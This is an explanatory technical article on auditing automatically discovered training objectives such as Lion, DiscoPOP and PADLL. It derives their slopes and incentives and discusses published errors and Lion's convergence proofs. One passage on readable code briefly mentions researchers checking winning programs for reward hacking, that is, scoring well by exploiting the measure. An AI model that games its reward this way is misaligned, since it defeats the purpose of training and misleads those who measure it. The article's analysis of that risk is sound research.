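# Auditing machine-discovered training objectives: readable code compared with neural networks

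## What discovered objectives are and what an audit must show

A machine-learning model learns by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. An objective, also called a loss, is a function that takes the model's output on some training data and returns a single number, which training lowers by changing the weights. For most of the field's history, people wrote these functions by hand. A discovered objective is one that an automated search found. The term also covers other learning rules, meaning any procedure that uses data to change the weights, since searches now find those too.

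Training proceeds in small steps. At each step, the computer calculates the gradient, which gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. The optimizer then uses the gradient to change the weights. The simplest optimizer moves each weight against its slope, and moves it further when the slope is steeper. Because this kind of training uses only the slope of the loss, adding 100 to the loss changes its value on every example but leaves the trained model exactly the same. Anyone who wants to know what a loss trains a model to do therefore has to examine the slope of the loss.

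The optimizer matters as well. In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) searched over short programs and found an optimizer called Lion. It blends the current gradient with a running average of earlier ones and keeps only the sign of the result. Apart from a separate term that shrinks the weights, each step therefore moves every weight by the same amount, however large or small its gradient.

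### The inner and the outer loop

*Evolved Policy Gradients* (Houthooft, Chen and colleagues, 2018) gives an early description of such a search. In the inner loop, an agent learns a task by minimising a candidate loss. The outer loop alters the loss so that agents trained with it earn more reward, and it ranks candidates by a score called the fitness. No formula gives the agent's final reward from the parameters of the loss, so every evaluation requires a complete training run. The outer loop therefore adds random noise to many copies of the loss, trains an agent with each copy, and shifts the parameters towards the copies whose agents did best.

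Fitness measures how well a model performs at the end of training. In the search that found the Lion optimizer, fitness was accuracy or prediction error on small tasks that one chip could finish in twenty minutes. *Discovered, Not Designed* (2026) describes a search for rules that train language models by reinforcement learning. Its fitness score is the share of 408 programming problems that a small model, after 15 training steps, solves on the first attempt. Neither score measures what the candidate rewards during training.

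### A preference loss and the search for its replacement

In *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models* (2024), Lu, Chan and colleagues ran an outer loop whose candidates were pieces of code. They wanted to replace direct preference optimization (DPO), the standard hand-designed loss for training a language model on people's preferences. Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023).

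The data for such a loss are preference pairs: a prompt with two answers, of which a human rater chose one and rejected the other. The reference model is a frozen copy of the language model as it stood before this stage of training. Both models assign a probability to any given answer, and the log-ratio difference ρ compares them:

ρ = log(p_model(chosen) / p_ref(chosen)) − log(p_model(rejected) / p_ref(rejected))

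In words, ρ is how much more the model favours the chosen over the rejected answer than the reference model does. It starts at zero. A coefficient β scales it, and the DPO loss is

log(1 + exp(−βρ)).

Suppose the reference model gives the chosen answer a log-probability of −40 and the rejected one −38. After some training, the model gives them −36 and −44. The chosen answer's log-probability has risen by 4 and the rejected one's has fallen by 6, so ρ is 10. With β at 0.05, the value in the 2024 search, βρ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.474, down from 0.693 at the start.

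*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) derives the formula from the older method, which first fits a reward model to the pairs and then trains the language model to maximize the reward minus β times a measure of its distance from the reference model. The exact solution to this second problem is to multiply the reference model's probability for each answer by exp(reward/β) and rescale. Solving for the reward gives β times the log of the ratio of the best model's probability to the reference model's, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Subtracting the rejected answer's reward from the chosen answer's cancels the prompt term and leaves βρ. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a standard account of paired comparisons, the probability that a rater prefers the chosen answer is then 1/(1 + exp(−βρ)), or 62 percent in the example. The DPO loss is the negative logarithm of that probability.

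The derivation also explains why a large β holds the model near its reference. With β at 0.05, the loss falls by 0.025 per unit of ρ at the start of training and still by 0.019 when ρ has reached 10. With β at 0.5, the rate drops from 0.25 to 0.003 over the same range, so the loss does little to move the model further once it has moved.

Other functions of βρ can replace the logarithm, and researchers had already published squared and hinge-shaped versions. Lu, Chan and colleagues gave GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, the code and scores of several established losses and asked it for a new one. A unit test checked that the proposed code ran and returned output of the right shape. If it failed, GPT-4 received the error message and tried again. The researchers then trained a 7-billion-parameter model with the valid candidate in place of DPO, keeping all other settings unchanged. GPT-4 also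 graded the trained model's answers on MT-Bench, a conversation benchmark, and the researchers added the score to the prompt for the next proposal.

About 100 candidates went through this cycle. The candidate with the highest fitness scored 7.978 out of 10, against 7.888 for DPO, but did no better than DPO on AlpacaEval 2.0, a separate test of single answers. The researchers singled out a different loss, which they named DiscoPOP, for its results on tasks outside the search and for its odd shape. Its fitness was 7.916. Little of the cycle concerns incentives. A loss with its sign reversed would pass a check on output shape, and only the benchmark score would count against it.

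### The forms a discovered objective can take

Rules for reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards for its actions, mostly use quantities other than ρ, such as the policy ratio and the advantage. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and the policy ratio is an action's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the old one. A ratio of 1.2 means the update made the action 20 percent more likely. The advantage is the reward the agent can expect after a certain action minus the reward it can expect on average in the same situation. If an action's advantage is positive, the agent would gain by taking that action more often.

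The search can produce very different kinds of output. Chen and colleagues evolved programs. They started with AdamW, the usual optimizer, randomly inserted, deleted and altered single statements, and repeated the process on the better performers. The same method can produce a loss, and *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a survey, cites Co-Reyes and colleagues for losses evolved as symbolic formulas. When a language model writes the candidates, as in the DiscoPOP search, the search needs far fewer of them. Much of the field's current work takes this approach. *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to whole update rules, and Li, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *RLDISCOVER*, apply it to the components of working reinforcement-learning programs.

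A neural objective is a network whose weights the search has tuned. Evolved Policy Gradients is one example. In 2020, *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* followed with Learned Policy Gradient, a network that determines both what an agent predicts and how it learns from those predictions. The most prominent recent example is DiscoRL, from Oh, Kemaev and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025).

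Finally, people can derive a formula from a network. In *Discovered Policy Optimisation*, Lu, Kuba and colleagues (2022) trained a network to serve as a drift function, the penalty on moving away from the current policy. They studied how it responded to the policy ratio and the advantage, then wrote a closed-form formula with the same features. Symbolic distillation automates this step. In the version tested by Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, a program evolves formulas until one closely matches the network's outputs. The formula is still separate from the network, so what an auditor establishes about it holds for models trained with the formula but may not hold for models trained with the network.

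| Year | Example | Form | What an auditor receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Evolved Policy Gradients, Houthooft and colleagues | Neural network | Weights of a loss network that takes the agent's recent history as input |
| 2022 | Discovered Policy Optimisation, Lu and colleagues | Formula distilled from a network | A penalty in terms of policy ratio and advantage |
| 2023 | Lion, Chen and colleagues | Evolved program | A few lines of optimizer code |
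| 2024 | DiscoPOP, Lu and colleagues | Code written by a language model | A loss function in Python |
| 2025 | DiscoRL, Oh and colleagues | Neural network | Weights of a network that defines the agent's loss |
| 2026 | RLDiscover, Li and colleagues | Code written by a language model | Modified functions inside a training program |

### Three questions for an audit

An audit must answer three questions, each of which needs its own kind of evidence: what the objective computes, what one training step rewards on a given example (the local incentive), and how the model will behave after many steps on real data (the training outcome).

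Readable code helps an auditor work out what a rule computes, but reading it may not be enough. By the end of the search that produced Lion, about 70 percent of the statements in the evolved programs had no effect on the result. After software removed these, one remaining line still computed a hyperbolic cosine and stored it in a variable that the next step overwrites. Two other lines update the running average, with the constants 0.899 and 1.109. Chen and colleagues treat the pair as equivalent to one update that keeps roughly 99 percent of the old average at each step. Multiplying the printed constants gives 99.7 percent, which makes the average's memory about three times as long. The difference may well be harmless, since they tested the simplified optimizer at length, but a reader would have to multiply the constants to notice it.

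Even when every symbol in the code is clear, a reader still has to derive the local incentive, because the code gives the loss's value and the incentive depends on its slope. Lu, Chan and colleagues had the DiscoPOP loss as a one-line formula and still called it surprising that part of its curve is not convex. A computer can calculate the slope at any chosen point as exactly for a neural objective as for readable code, but a neural objective has no compact expression from which a person could derive the slope at all the other points.

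DPO shows that the same incentive can lead to very different outcomes. The slope of its loss has the same sign everywhere, so increasing ρ lowers the loss on any pair. In the earlier example, ρ would still be 10 and the loss 0.474 if the log-probability of the chosen answer fell from −40 to −42 and that of the rejected answer fell from −38 to −50. Yet the model would then be about seven times less likely to give the answer that the rater preferred. Whether training produces this result or the earlier one depends on the data, the optimizer, and how far the two answers depend on the same weights, none of which appear in the formula.

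Chance also affects the results. When Li and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm three times with the same evolved program, changing only the random seed, the returns were 2.9, 2887.3 and 3.9.

An auditor also can't infer what an objective does from a good result. High fitness means that models did well on the tasks used in the search, but not which pushes from the objective produced that result or whether they would help on other tasks. Chen and colleagues found that their candidates' fitness kept rising after performance on larger tasks had begun to fall. This happened early in half of 50 search runs.

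### What each side claims

The claimed advantage of code is that people can read, analyse and change it. Chen and colleagues write that programs are "easier to analyze, comprehend and transfer to new tasks" than neural networks, and add that a program's length roughly measures its complexity, which helps in picking simpler candidates. Li and colleagues offer their programs as mechanisms "to inspect, test, and adapt". They also read each winning program for signs of reward hacking, that is, scoring well by exploiting the measure instead of doing the task. Goldie and colleagues say that an interpretable rule is useful for analysing how the rule behaves and what this implies for safety.

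The claims that a discovered rule can be understood, transferred to new tasks and edited need different evidence. Reading the code can show what the rule computes, but only training results can show whether it transfers. Editing requires both. Readable code let Chen and colleagues find and delete an arcsine and a clipping step in Lion, and they justified the deletion with training runs in which they saw no drop in quality.

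The main argument for networks is that, as Oh and colleagues put it, a network "can be much more flexible than simple mathematical equations". In DiscoRL, the agent makes extra predictions whose meaning is determined by the search rather than assigned by a person. A person would struggle to write a rule for using these predictions before their meaning is fixed. Houthooft and colleagues similarly hoped that, because their loss network takes in the agent's recent history, it could in principle encourage exploration, or infer an environment's properties and adjust the learning to them.

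The evidence on how well such rules generalize is mixed. Chen and colleagues objected in 2023 that neural optimizers, usually trained on a few small tasks, struggle with much larger models. Oh and colleagues report that DiscoRL performs well in environments not used in the search, and with agents that have many more parameters than those used for discovery. DiscoRL is a reinforcement-learning rule rather than an optimizer, so this result does not fully refute the objection, but the objection no longer holds as a general claim about networks.

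The two camps hardly contradict each other on legibility. Code can be easier to understand even if no short program expresses the best rule. The choice is then how much expressive power to give up for legibility, and someone may have to make it before the search starts. Lu, Kuba and colleagues did so in 2022. They could have fed their drift network statistics on training progress or information about the task, but they kept to the policy ratio and the advantage, partly because more inputs would have made the result harder to analyse.

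## Deriving what a training step rewards: the DiscoPOP loss

Once an auditor knows what a loss computes, the next job is to work out its slope. The DiscoPOP loss is short enough to differentiate by hand. Oddly, at the start of training, it rewards the model on every pair for moving towards the answer the rater rejected.

### The formula and its slope

Lu and colleagues also call this loss LRML, for log ratio modulated loss. It mixes DPO's logistic loss with an exponential loss, in proportions that depend on ρ. With x standing for βρ, the formula is

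f(x) = (1 − s) · log(1 + e^(−x)) + s · e^(−x), where s = σ(x/τ).

The sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at z = 0. The constant τ = 0.05 controls how steeply s rises. If the model strongly favours the rejected answer, s is close to 0 and the loss is almost the same as DPO's. If it strongly favours the chosen answer, s is close to 1 and the loss is almost entirely the exponential one. At the start of training, ρ is zero and the two losses have equal weight.

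The paper prints this formula four times, twice with a sign error. One printing has s − 1 instead of 1 − s, which would make the loss fall without limit as the model came to prefer rejected answers. Another has e^(x) instead of e^(−x), which would make the loss rise without limit as the model came to prefer chosen answers. The formula above matches GPT-4's code, which was used to train the models.

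The product rule of calculus gives the slope:

f′(x) = (s(1 − s)/τ) · (e^(−x) − log(1 + e^(−x))) − (1 − s)/(1 + e^x) − s · e^(−x).

The two subtracted terms are the slopes of the logistic and exponential losses, each multiplied by its weight. They make the loss fall as ρ rises, just as in DPO. The remaining term comes from the change in the weights. As ρ rises, weight moves from the logistic loss to the exponential loss, which is always larger, so this term pushes the loss up. Because the term is divided by τ, a τ of 0.05 multiplies it by 20.

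At x = 0 the factor s(1 − s)/τ is 0.25/0.05, or 5, and the gap between the two losses is 1 − ln 2, about 0.307. So

f′(0) = 5(1 − ln 2) − 0.25 − 0.5 ≈ 1.53 − 0.75 = +0.78.

DPO's slope at the same point is −0.5, so the first DPO step raises ρ and the first DiscoPOP step lowers it. A reader can check the sign without calculus by evaluating each loss at two points. With β at 0.05, moving ρ from 0 to 0.1 raises the DiscoPOP loss from 0.8466 to 0.8504 and lowers the DPO loss from 0.6931 to 0.6907.

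Lu and colleagues describe this feature with the opposite sign, writing that the function surprisingly has "negative gradients at the starting point ρ=0". DPO's gradient at zero is also negative, so the description, taken literally, would match DPO and not be surprising. They may have meant the direction of the update, which is the negative of the gradient. Their plot of the slopes runs from −0.04 to 0.04, a range that includes the +0.039 per unit of ρ that the formula gives at β = 0.05. But a reader who relied on their description without checking the derivation would infer the wrong incentive.

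### The shape of the loss at the search's own setting

At β = 0.05, the value used in the search, the loss has a valley to the left of the starting point and a barrier to the right. Lu and colleagues give the coordinates of both turning points, and the formula reproduces them. The other entries in the table are calculations from the formula. Slopes are per unit of ρ, and a positive slope means training lowers ρ.

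| ρ | DiscoPOP loss | DiscoPOP slope | DPO slope | Effect of DiscoPOP on this pair alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.974 | −0.031 | −0.031 | Towards the chosen answer |
| −2.37 | 0.786 | 0 | −0.026 | None (bottom of the valley) |
| 0 | 0.847 | +0.039 | −0.025 | Towards the rejected answer |
| 1 | 0.875 | +0.014 | −0.024 | Towards the rejected answer |
| 1.44 | 0.878 | 0 | −0.024 | None (top of the barrier) |
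| 2 | 0.874 | −0.015 | −0.024 | Towards the chosen answer |
| 10 | 0.607 | −0.030 | −0.019 | Towards the chosen answer |

If a model trains on only one pair, in small steps, the pair's ρ starts at 0 and falls until it stops at −2.37. At that point, the odds the model gives the chosen answer against the rejected one are about 10.7 times lower than the reference model's. Training has moved the model toward the rejected answer, even though the loss has fallen from 0.847 to 0.786.

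In a real run, updates on other pairs may change this pair's ρ before the model trains on it. If they raise it to ρ = 1, the model slightly favours the chosen answer relative to the reference, but the loss still pushes ρ back into the valley. If they raise it to ρ = 2, the pair is past the barrier and the loss keeps pushing ρ up. The loss is nearly the same at the two points, 0.875 and 0.874, so its values alone don't show that it pushes the two pairs in opposite directions.

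The barrier is low but wide. A pair's loss rises by only 0.032 from the start to the top, but the pair must reach a ρ of about 4.8 before its loss is lower than at the bottom of the valley.

For positive ρ, the slope of the exponential term is −e^(−x), which shrinks as the difference grows. This contradicts Lu and colleagues' description, which says that when ρ is large the exponential term dominates and "emphasizes larger differences more strongly". Well past the barrier, DiscoPOP's slope is still steeper than DPO's at the same point, by a factor of 1 + e^(−x), which is about 1.6 at ρ = 10 and approaches 1 further out. An exponential loss puts its heaviest emphasis on badly misranked pairs, where e^(−x) is huge, but DiscoPOP switches the exponential term off for those pairs.

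### What changes when β changes

β enters the formula above only through x = βρ, so the curve keeps its heights and stretches or shrinks sideways. The bottom of the valley is at x ≈ −0.119 and the top of the barrier at x ≈ 0.072, whatever β is. In terms of ρ both positions scale as 1/β, and the starting slope per unit of ρ is 0.784β, which is positive at every β.

GPT-4's own code behaves differently, because it applied the sigmoid to ρ and left β out of the weight, an error that Lu and colleagues corrected before they varied β. With s = σ(ρ), the starting slope per unit of ρ is

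(1 − ln 2)/4 − 0.75β ≈ 0.077 − 0.75β.

The generated code and the corrected version coincide at β = 0.05. In the generated code, the slope turns negative above a β of about 0.10, and the valley disappears from about 0.11. The correction stopped β from altering the shape of the loss, as intended, but it also made the start reversed at every β, including values where the generated code would have pushed in the right direction.

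| β | Bottom of valley (ρ) | Top of barrier (ρ) | Starting slope, corrected formula | Starting slope, generated code | Starting slope, DPO | IMDb run with the corrected formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −11.9 | 7.2 | +0.008 | +0.069 | −0.005 | Mostly negative reviews |
| 0.05 | −2.4 | 1.4 | +0.039 | +0.039 | −0.025 | Converged |
| 0.25 | −0.47 | 0.29 | +0.20 | −0.11 | −0.13 | Converged |
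| 1 | −0.12 | 0.07 | +0.78 | −0.67 | −0.5 | Converged |
| 5 | −0.024 | 0.014 | +3.9 | −3.7 | −2.5 | Collapsed |

The last column comes from an experiment on IMDb film reviews. Lu and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small early language model from OpenAI, on preference pairs to continue a review in a positive tone from its first two to eight tokens (words or pieces of words). They repeated the training with nine values of β from 0.01 to 5, and a separate classifier scored the tone of the continuations. The runs with β between 0.025 and 1 converged and scored between roughly 0.86 and 0.98.

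At β = 0.01 the model got stuck writing predominantly negative reviews and scored about 0.15. Lu and colleagues suspect that the loss was caught in the minimum at negative ρ, and the formula fits that explanation well. At this β a pair must reach ρ ≈ 7.2 to pass the barrier, five times as far as in the search. The minimum on the other side is at ρ = −11.9, where the odds have shifted towards the rejected review, which in this dataset is the negative one, by a factor of about 140,000.

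An auditor could have suspected this failure from the formula alone, before anyone trained a model. Lu and colleagues report observing it during the experiment, and they use the local minimum to explain it afterwards. However, the auditor couldn't have told from the formula where the failure begins. At β = 0.025 the barrier is at ρ ≈ 2.9, twice as far out as in the search, and that run converged.

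Training failed differently at β = 2.5 and β = 5. The loss spiked sharply, then read zero, and the model's outputs became NaN, the value computers use for an undefined number. Lu and colleagues suggest that this was caused by a large gradient in the non-convex part of the loss, where the curve bends downwards around the barrier, and that clipping the gradient might help. The formula gives this explanation only limited support. Between the valley and the barrier the slope never exceeds about 0.82β, while the slope of plain DPO approaches β on badly misranked pairs. At high β, DiscoPOP differs from DPO in that its slope changes sign twice within a very narrow interval, which is 0.04 units of ρ wide at β = 5.

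Numerical overflow is another possible cause of the collapses, and it is easier to see in the code than in the mathematics. When x is very negative, the exponential term should vanish because its weight s is practically zero. But the code computes e^(−x) before multiplying by s. In 32-bit arithmetic, e^(−x) overflows to infinity once x falls below about −88.7. By then s has rounded to exactly zero, and zero times infinity is NaN. A single such pair makes the gradient for the whole batch unusable, and the update then corrupts every model weight. The overflow occurs when ρ falls below about −18 at β = 5, −35 at β = 2.5 and −1,770 at β = 0.05. Just before it, the loss on the pair would have reached about 89, which would look like a sharp spike. This doesn't prove that overflow caused the collapses, and a large update may well have pushed the pairs that far first. But the two explanations call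 for different repairs, because clipping can't fix a gradient that is already NaN.

### From one pair to a training run

DiscoPOP can work, despite what the derivation so far might suggest. At the β used in the search, the trained model scored slightly above DPO on MT-Bench. One such model, Sakana AI's *DiscoPOP-zephyr-7b-gemma*, is available to download, and its training differed from that of a published DPO model only in the loss. The IMDb runs converged over a forty-fold range of β, even though the starting slope pointed towards the rejected answers in every run.

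On the first step, every pair has the same reversed slope because every pair starts at ρ = 0, so the reversal does not average out over a batch. The gradient of the DiscoPOP loss on any batch is then −1.57 times the DPO gradient on that batch (0.784 divided by −0.5). With plain gradient descent, the first step goes in exactly the opposite direction from DPO's and is 1.57 times as long. These experiments used AdamW, which divides out most of the gradient's overall size, so the first step should be about as long as DPO's and still opposite.

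After that step the pairs spread out, and their interactions begin to matter. For a small step of plain gradient descent with step size η, the change in ρ on pair i is approximately

Δρ_i ≈ −η · β · Σ_j f′(βρ_j) · K_ij,

where the sum runs over the pairs j in the batch (a batch average only changes η) and K_ij measures how far pairs i and j depend on the same weights in the same way. If K_ij is positive, an update that raises ρ on pair j also raises it on pair i. If K_ij is negative, the update lowers it. The local incentive of the loss on pair i is only one term of this sum, the one with j = i, and the others can outweigh it.

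Noise gives some pairs a chance to cross the barrier, because each update uses a small batch but also moves many pairs outside it. If the pairs mostly agree about what makes an answer good, those that cross may then move the others across, because the slope is asymmetric. A pair at the bottom of the valley has zero slope and stops pulling the others down, while a pair beyond the barrier keeps pushing towards chosen answers. That push peaks at about 0.75β near ρ = 5 (at β = 0.05), compared with 0.44β for DPO at the same point, and fades only slowly after that. This is an inference from the formula, and testing it would require logging ρ for individual pairs from the first steps on.

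The optimizer's step size probably matters as well. AdamW's rescaling makes the length of a step depend little on β, while the valley narrows as β grows. Suppose the first step lowers ρ by 1. At β = 0.01, the pair is still high on the slope into the valley. At β = 1, it has already passed the bottom at −0.12, and the loss there pushes back towards the chosen answer almost exactly as DPO would. The next steps can then carry the pair across a barrier that is also very narrow. If so, the reversed start is most dangerous at low β, which is consistent with the one run that ended in negative reviews.

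The valley is small compared with the distance that training normally covers. The model card *zephyr-gemma-dpo*, which a user posted on Hugging Face, describes a DPO run from the same starting model on an unnamed dataset. At the end of that run, βρ averaged 1.84 on the evaluation pairs. The DiscoPOP barrier is at a βρ of 0.072, about 4% of that value. A model that gets past the barrier early spends nearly all of its training where DiscoPOP and DPO push in the same direction.

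Even so, one measurement suggests a lasting effect. During the 7-billion-parameter runs, Lu and colleagues tracked accuracy, the share of evaluation pairs with a positive ρ, for DPO, PADLL (another loss from the same search), DiscoPOP and SLiC (an older hinge-shaped loss). DiscoPOP had the lowest accuracy of the four, as one would expect from a loss that lets pairs settle at ρ = −2.37. Lu and colleagues draw a different conclusion, that accuracy correlates only weakly with the benchmark score. Both can be true, because a model may rank more of the recorded pairs wrongly and still write answers that GPT-4 grades higher. One can't predict from the slope of the loss which of the two measures will suffer.

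### Does the valley catch bad labels?

Lu and colleagues offer a more favourable reading of the valley. They suggest that the reversed start might help by adding randomness, or by acting as a curriculum, which puts the training examples into a useful order. In an appendix, they also propose that the valley catches noisy pairs, whose labels are wrong or close to arbitrary. A loss that stopped training the model on such pairs would protect it from learning their mistakes. DPO's slope never reaches zero, so it never stops training the model on a pair.

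To test the idea, they sorted the IMDb training pairs by their position on the curve. The dataset includes a separate classifier's positivity score for every review, so they could average the absolute difference between the two reviews' scores within each group. A small difference means the two reviews are hard to tell apart.

| Region of the curve | Share of pairs | Mean score difference, as printed |
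|---|---|---|
| Left of the valley's bottom | 6.22% | 4.086 |
| Between the bottom and the barrier | 1.35% | 0.981 |
| Right of the barrier | 92.43% | 1.141 |
| All pairs | 100% | 3.861 |

The pairs between the two turning points do have the smallest difference, and Lu and colleagues take this as empirical support. But the rows are inconsistent, because weighting the three group means by their shares gives an overall mean of 1.32, not the 3.861 in the last row. Swapping either the means or the shares of the left and right groups gives exactly 3.861. The published NeurIPS version has the same numbers.

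The confidence intervals in the paper also suggest a swap. The interval around 4.086 is 0.090 wide, nearly as narrow as the 0.086 interval for the full dataset. That width is expected for a group containing 92 percent of the pairs but would be rather surprising for a group of 6 percent, so the mean of 4.086 very likely belongs with the share of 92.43 percent. It is harder to tell from the table alone which side of the curve that large group is on. If it were on the left, the model would have learned to favour the rejected review on nine pairs in ten, which happened at β = 0.01 but hardly fits a run that converged. It is more likely that the two means were swapped.

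On that reading, the evidence for the hypothesis is weaker. The 92 percent of pairs to the right of the barrier are easy, with a mean difference of 4.09. The pairs in the middle are hard, with a mean difference of 0.98, but so are the misranked pairs to the left of the valley's bottom, at 1.14, and those two means differ with only marginal significance (p = 0.043). The table would then show that the model fails to rank close pairs confidently. Any preference loss might produce that pattern, and the table has no DPO run for comparison. A close pair also isn't necessarily mislabelled, since the label is still correct if the preferred review is only slightly more positive than the other.

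The boundaries between the groups are also a problem. The paper labels −2.37 and 1.44 as values of βρ, but they are the turning points only if they are values of ρ at β = 0.05. In units of βρ, the turning points are −0.119 and 0.072. If the sorting used βρ, then at β = 0.05 the middle group would stretch from ρ = −47 to ρ = 29, and most of that range would lie outside the valley. Rerunning the analysis with the boundaries stated in ρ, and with a DPO model trained on the same pairs, would settle most of these problems, and each IMDb run took only about half an hour.

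The derivation neither supports nor contradicts the hypothesis. The loss depends only on ρ, which starts at zero for both clean and noisy pairs, so it initially pushes them towards the valley equally hard. If noisy pairs do stay in the valley, it must be because the rest of the data fails to pull them out, which again depends on the shared weights rather than the formula.

### A loss whose slope and value disagree

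PADLL, short for performance adaptive decay logistic loss, did well alongside DiscoPOP on tasks outside the search. It is DPO's loss with a multiplier:

0.9 · log(1 + e^(−βρ)) when ρ ≥ 0, and 0.45 · log(1 + e^(−βρ)) when ρ < 0.

The slope is negative on both sides of zero, so gradient training pushes every pair towards the chosen answer. But it pushes half as hard, relative to the logistic slope at that point, on a pair that the model currently ranks the wrong way compared with the reference model. This is an odd priority, especially since the constant responsible is named a mismatch penalty in the code.

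The loss jumps from 0.45 · ln 2 (about 0.31) just below ρ = 0 to 0.9 · ln 2 (about 0.62) at zero, so the loss on a pair doubles when the model starts to rank it correctly. With β at 0.05, ρ has to reach about 17.6 before the loss falls back to 0.31. A pair at ρ = −20, which the model ranks badly wrong, has a loss of 0.59, lower than that of a pair at exactly zero.

The jump at ρ = 0 contributes nothing to the gradient, because the code tests whether ρ is negative and automatic differentiation, the procedure that computes the slopes, treats the result as a constant. The jump does affect methods that compare loss values. A line search, for example, tries a step and keeps it only if the loss has gone down. A step that moved a pair from ρ = −0.5 to ρ = +0.5 would raise the PADLL loss from 0.32 to 0.61, so a line search on that pair alone would reject the step. Near ρ = 0, an evolutionary method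 that perturbed the model's weights and kept the copies with the lowest loss would favour copies that rank the pair slightly wrong. So would an engineer who used PADLL on held-out pairs to decide which checkpoint, or saved copy of the model, to keep. The loss therefore gives opposite incentives around ρ = 0, depending on whether the training procedure uses its slope or its value.

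## Proving properties of a short learning rule

An auditor who computes the slope of a loss at seven values of ρ could still miss a change of sign between two of them. A proof covers every input, as long as its assumptions hold. For example, the slope of the DPO loss is −β/(1 + e^(βρ)), which is negative at every ρ because β and the exponential are both positive. Proofs about rules with momentum or penalties take more work.

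### Lion keeps every weight in a box

Lion stores one running average of past gradients, the momentum m. Write x for the weights, g for the current gradient, η for the learning rate (the step size) and λ for the weight decay. One step is then

c = β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

x ← x − η(sign(c) + λx)

m ← β₂m + (1 − β₂)g.

By default β₁ is 0.9 and β₂ is 0.99, so the current gradient makes up 10 percent of the mixture c but only 1 percent of the stored average.

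If a weight x is larger than 1/λ, then λx exceeds 1. Since sign(c) is at least −1, the bracket is positive and the weight shrinks whatever the gradient. A weight below −1/λ rises for the same reason. With λ = 10, the limit is 0.1. If η is 0.001, a weight of 0.15 falls to 0.1495 when the gradient term works against the shrinkage (sign(c) = −1), and to 0.1475 when it adds to it (sign(c) = +1). Even in the slower case, each step removes a fraction ηλ of the excess over the limit, here 1 percent, so the excess halves about every 69 steps.

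A weight inside the limits can't leave them, provided ηλ is below 1. The update is the same as

x ← (1 − ηλ)x + ηλ · (−sign(c)/λ),

a weighted average of the present value and a number between −1/λ and 1/λ.

Lion's weight decay puts a hard limit on how large each weight can get, which weight decay doesn't usually do. With plain gradient descent, as *Cautious Weight Decay* (2025) explains, weight decay amounts to adding a penalty on the squared size of the weights, and a weight can grow to any size if that lowers the loss enough.

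Chen and colleagues advise a smaller learning rate η and a larger λ than for AdamW, to maintain the effective strength of the decay, ηλ. But the position of the walls depends on λ alone, so a user who divides η by ten and multiplies λ by ten makes the box ten times narrower. The program that the search produced has a decay constant of 0.4602, which puts the walls at ±2.17.

### From the wall to a convergence proof

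The argument so far shows where the weights end up, but not that Lion lowers the loss once they are there. In October 2023, about eight months after Lion's publication, Chen, Liu and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin (a different Chen) posted a proof in *Lion Secretly Solves Constrained Optimization, As Lyapunov Predicts* (2023). By their account Lion solves the problem

minimise f(x) subject to |xᵢ| ≤ 1/λ for every weight i,

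where f is the training loss. Google had already deployed Lion in a model for search advertising when it published the optimizer, so the rule was in commercial use before this account of it existed.

The difficulty is that momentum can carry the weights uphill, so f need not fall at every step. Chen, Liu and colleagues therefore looked for a Lyapunov function, a quantity that can only fall or stay level as the system moves. Theirs depends on the momentum as well as the weights. Inside the box, with the signs used above, it is

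H(x, m) = f(x) + C · Σᵢ(|mᵢ| + λxᵢmᵢ),

where C is a positive constant that depends on Lion's settings. Since λxᵢ lies between −1 and 1, no term of the sum is negative, and all of them vanish when the momentum is zero. So H is never below f, its lowest value for given weights is f itself, and minimising H comes to the same thing as minimising f inside the box.

The formula is hard to guess from the code. Chen, Liu and colleagues found it by working backwards, "with some guesswork", from inequalities they knew to be true, and they say they still lack a physical intuition for it.

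The theorem for finite steps assumes that the slope of f changes smoothly, that β₂ is larger than β₁, and that every gradient is exact, whereas real training estimates gradients from small batches. The result also holds only up to an error proportional to the learning rate, because the size of a sign does not shrink as the weights approach a minimum.

The constant also needs checking. For finite steps, the copy of the paper in the US National Science Foundation's repository gives C as β₁/(ηλ(1 − β₁) + 1 − β₂), but converting the paper's small-step formula gives η times that. With η = 0.001, λ = 1 and the default β values, the printed constant is 89 and the converted one is 0.089. The theorem requires H not to rise. For the loss f(x) = −x, with weight and momentum starting at zero, one step raises H from 0 to 0.89 with the printed constant and lowers it to −0.0001 with the converted one. The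 error affects neither the box nor the small-step proof, but an engineer who logged H during training with the printed formula would think something had broken.

The experiments match the theory well. On a toy loss whose minimum lies at 1.5 on one axis, the limits of ±1/λ should start to exclude the minimum once λ passes 1/1.5, or 0.67. Chen, Liu and colleagues saw the final loss start to rise when λ was about 0.6. When they trained ResNet-18, a small image classifier, with λ = 10, its weights were within ±0.1 after about 200 steps.

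### Adding noise to the proof

Later work has mostly tried to remove the assumption of exact gradients. Sfyraki and Wang (2025), in *Lions and Muons*, showed that Lion with weight decay is exactly a stochastic version of Frank–Wolfe, a 1956 method for constrained problems. A Frank–Wolfe step finds the point in the permitted region that minimizes a linear approximation of the loss, then moves part of the way there. When the region is a box, that point is a corner with coordinates −sign(c)/λ, and the weighted average above is the partial move. *Training Neural Networks at Any Scale* (2025) concludes that the decay factor therefore determines how far each step goes, while the nominal learning rate only helps to set the size of the region.

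Sfyraki and Wang assume that the weights start inside the box, that the loss is smooth, and that the gradient errors average zero and have bounded variance. Under these conditions Lion approaches a KKT point, where no small permitted change lowers the loss to first order. This need not be the best point in the box. Convergence can also be slow. According to *Convergence Analysis of the Lion Optimizer in Centralized and Distributed Settings* (2025), an earlier proof by Dong and colleagues gives an error bound proportional to √d/T^(1/4) for d weights and T steps, so halving the bound takes sixteen times as many steps.

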